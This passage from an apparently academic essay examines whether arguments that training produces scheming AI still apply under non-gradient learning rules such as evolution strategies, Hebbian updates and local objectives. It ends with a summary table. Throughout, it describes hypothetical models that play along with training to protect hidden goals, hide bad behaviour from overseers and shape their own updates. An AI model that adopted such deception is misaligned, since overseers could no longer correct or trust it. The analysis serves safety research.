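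ES would change these weights even without weight decay, because it moves them at random. In Hoy and colleagues' first task, the random-walk formula gives a typical movement of about 0.0014 per weight. This drift might eventually break a dormant scheming routine, but it could equally break a dormant safeguard, such as a refusal that is rarely needed during training. Random feedback does not change the inactive ReLU unit, because its update still includes the unit's slope, which is zero.

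A Hebbian rule with steady decay weakens connections that are never active, whether or not they would be useful later, but it strengthens a circuit that is often active, even one that only wastes computation. Premise 1 fails for such rules because the update doesn't depend on the loss.

Carlsmith argues, more speculatively, that a schemer would perform worse because it lacks the right tastes and habits. A bricklayer who loves stacking bricks will probably do it better than one who stacks them for a million years to earn money for paperclips. The argument depends on how well each model does the task, so it applies to any rule that selects for performance.

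### A goal that forms early

The remaining arguments are about the order of events in training. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of his report, begins with a proxy goal, meaning one that usually goes along with reward but isn't what the developers intended:

1. The model develops a proxy goal that extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of time whose consequences training rewards or penalizes.
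2. Training doesn't remove this goal before the model understands that it is being trained.
3. The model then plays along, partly to stop training from changing its goal.
4. Its good behaviour leaves training with no reason to change the goal, which persists.

The model ends up as a schemer. Premises 2 and 4 concern training and require high path dependence, since an early goal must influence the final model.

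Carlsmith considers premise 1 one of the weaker parts of the story, because being curious or seeking power during an episode doesn't require caring about what happens after it. It is easier to argue that training would produce some dangerous habits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that training will reinforce useful habits such as acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behaviour from overseers. Any training rule that rewards results could reinforce these habits.

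Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, defends premise 2. If a proxy goal agrees with the intended one in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% can correct it, so progress slows. Meanwhile the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works. In Xu's toy example, the model becomes able to deceive at step 125, long before its goal is reliable. Xu doubts that adding examples that separate the two goals would favour alignment, because a deceptive model that understands the intended goal would also handle them well. For a model that should pick apples but takes any round red thing off a tree, such examples could include red ornaments.

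Gradient estimators slow down in the same way, and noise could make this worse, since rare corrections produce only a weak signal. This matters for fine-tuning, the main use of ES on language models so far. Hubinger guessed that training a model only to predict text wouldn't make it deceptive, because the objective is so simple. He thought fine-tuning for something like human approval was riskier.

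But the noise in ES weakens premise 4. Once a model plays along with training, its exact goal no longer affects its score, so ES can change the goal at random. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a similar objection about gradient descent, that a schemer's goal might "float around" even after it starts playing along. A model that expects its goal to change anyway has less reason to scheme to protect it.

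Large noise might also move ES away from fragile deception, since scores would fall if some of the noisy copies misjudged when to pretend to be aligned. Robust deception would survive, and so would fragile deception if the noise were very small.

The argument mostly holds for pseudo-gradients, though they can change which features a network learns first. With local objectives, whether it holds depends on where the network stores its goal. Higher layers can't correct a feature that a lower layer learned early, so a goal stored there may persist, but a goal that depends on several layers may never form. If a local rule ignores reward altogether, premise 3 fails too, because acting to earn reward wouldn't protect the goal.

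### The nearest goal that earns full reward

In Carlsmith's other story, the model isn't a schemer when it comes to understand training, and training turns it into one:

1. At that point, the model's goal earns less than full reward.
2. The model already knows enough about training to earn full reward by playing along.
3. The easiest change that would earn full reward is one that gives the model a reason to play along.
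4. Training makes the easiest change.

Hubinger's example is a model whose goal is to get gold coins in the current episode. If training removes the time limit from that goal, the model can use its existing ability to plan to perform well in training as a way of getting more coins later. Without that change, training would have to correct many small errors in the model's representation of what its developers want.

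Premise 3 is open to doubt even under gradient descent. Training has already pushed the model towards something like the intended goal, so correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty might be easier than creating an ambition to escape. But many goals lead to scheming, so the nearest goal is probably one of them. Carlsmith compares this to a neighbourhood with 100 Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. If a model's goal is a messy collection of habits focused on the current episode, however, redirecting all of them towards the distant future could be much harder than improving them.

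Premise 4 depends most directly on gradient descent, because by "easiest" Carlsmith means roughly the direction in which reward rises fastest. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, he bases an objection on this definition. The gradient reflects only the effects of tiny changes, and caring about a slightly more distant future may not increase reward. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. A tiny change to the connections in the man's brain probably wouldn't make him care about the distant future. If every step has to increase reward, training may never produce a schemer. But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, since people have wrongly thought that small steps couldn't produce an eye.

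Large noise weakens this objection. Suppose reward stays flat until the weights have moved a distance of 1 in one direction, then jumps, so the gradient at the start is zero. Under ES with σ = 0.1, practically no copies would reach the jump, but with σ = 0.5 about 2.3% would. With 30 copies per update, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 50%, so ES could find an improvement that gradient descent would miss.

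In a large network, random noise rarely makes the many coordinated changes needed for a new goal. With σ = 0.01, each perturbed copy moves only about 0.01 along any particular direction, however far it moves in total. Methods that keep only their highest-scoring copy, such as a genetic algorithm, can exploit a rare jump more easily than evolution strategies (ES), which average all their copies.

Pseudo-gradients also take small steps, but not in the direction where reward rises fastest, so the easiest goal to reach could differ from the one under gradient descent. Random feedback can raise the loss for a while, as it did in the two-weight network with B = −1. This might carry a network across a region that gradient descent would avoid, though there is no reason to think a schemer is more likely to be on the other side.

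With separate local objectives, premise 4 mostly fails. Removing the time limit from a goal helps only through planning elsewhere in the network, and the layer that stores the goal receives no signal about that benefit. If the goal and the planning are in the same block, the argument still applies.

### Influence on one's own updates

A model that understands its training might behave in ways that influence its own updates. This requires only that the updates depend on the model's behaviour, for example through a reward, so it could happen without gradients.

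Existing experiments use reinforcement learning on language models, so they don't separate the effect of reward from that of gradient descent. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that such training can strengthen behaviour that depends on oversight, even without examples of that behaviour. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment testing as evolutionary selection among models with inherited, changing beliefs. In most of its simulations, deceptive models with high test scores took over the population. Better evaluators combined with adaptive tests prevented this. The simulations illustrate how selection by testing could favour deception, but not how often this would happen in real networks.

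A Hebbian rule with no reward doesn't favour good behaviour over bad. But if the system keeps learning in use, its actions can affect what it encounters next, and therefore how its weights change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) predicts that AIs' motives will change during deployment, especially if they learn continually or gain control over their own learning. It also suggests that reflection might shape a model's motives more than training does, and reflection could happen under any learning rule that can produce it.

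The table compares how the arguments apply to networks capable enough to scheme. So far, neither random feedback nor purely local rules have come close to training such a network.

| Argument | Premise about training | Gradient estimators | Pseudo-gradients | Local objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimization | Selects models by overall score | Survives | Survives | Mainly within large blocks |
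| Counting | Picks high-scoring models roughly by volume | Survives, perhaps stronger for ES | Partly survives | Unclear; fails without selection for reward |
| Simplicity | Favours models with short descriptions | Survives as well as it does for backpropagation | Partly survives | Needs a new premise |
| Speed (against scheming) | Responds to small costs | Weaker under noise | Probably survives | May be stronger within one forward pass |
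| Proxy goal | Lets an early goal persist | Survives, but ES may move the goal | Mostly survives | Unclear; fails without reward |
| Nearest goal | Makes the easiest change that earns full reward | Survives if noise is small | Weaker | Fails between blocks |
| Incremental changes may not pay (against scheming) | Responds only to tiny changes | Survives if noise is small | Mostly survives | Survives, perhaps stronger |
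| Removal of unhelpful machinery (against scheming) | Adjusts every weight by its effect on the loss | Survives on average; ES also disturbs inactive machinery | Partly survives | Fails for Hebbian rules; otherwise only within a block |
| Influence on one's own updates | Makes updates depend on behaviour | Survives | Survives | Needs a reward or inputs that depend on actions |
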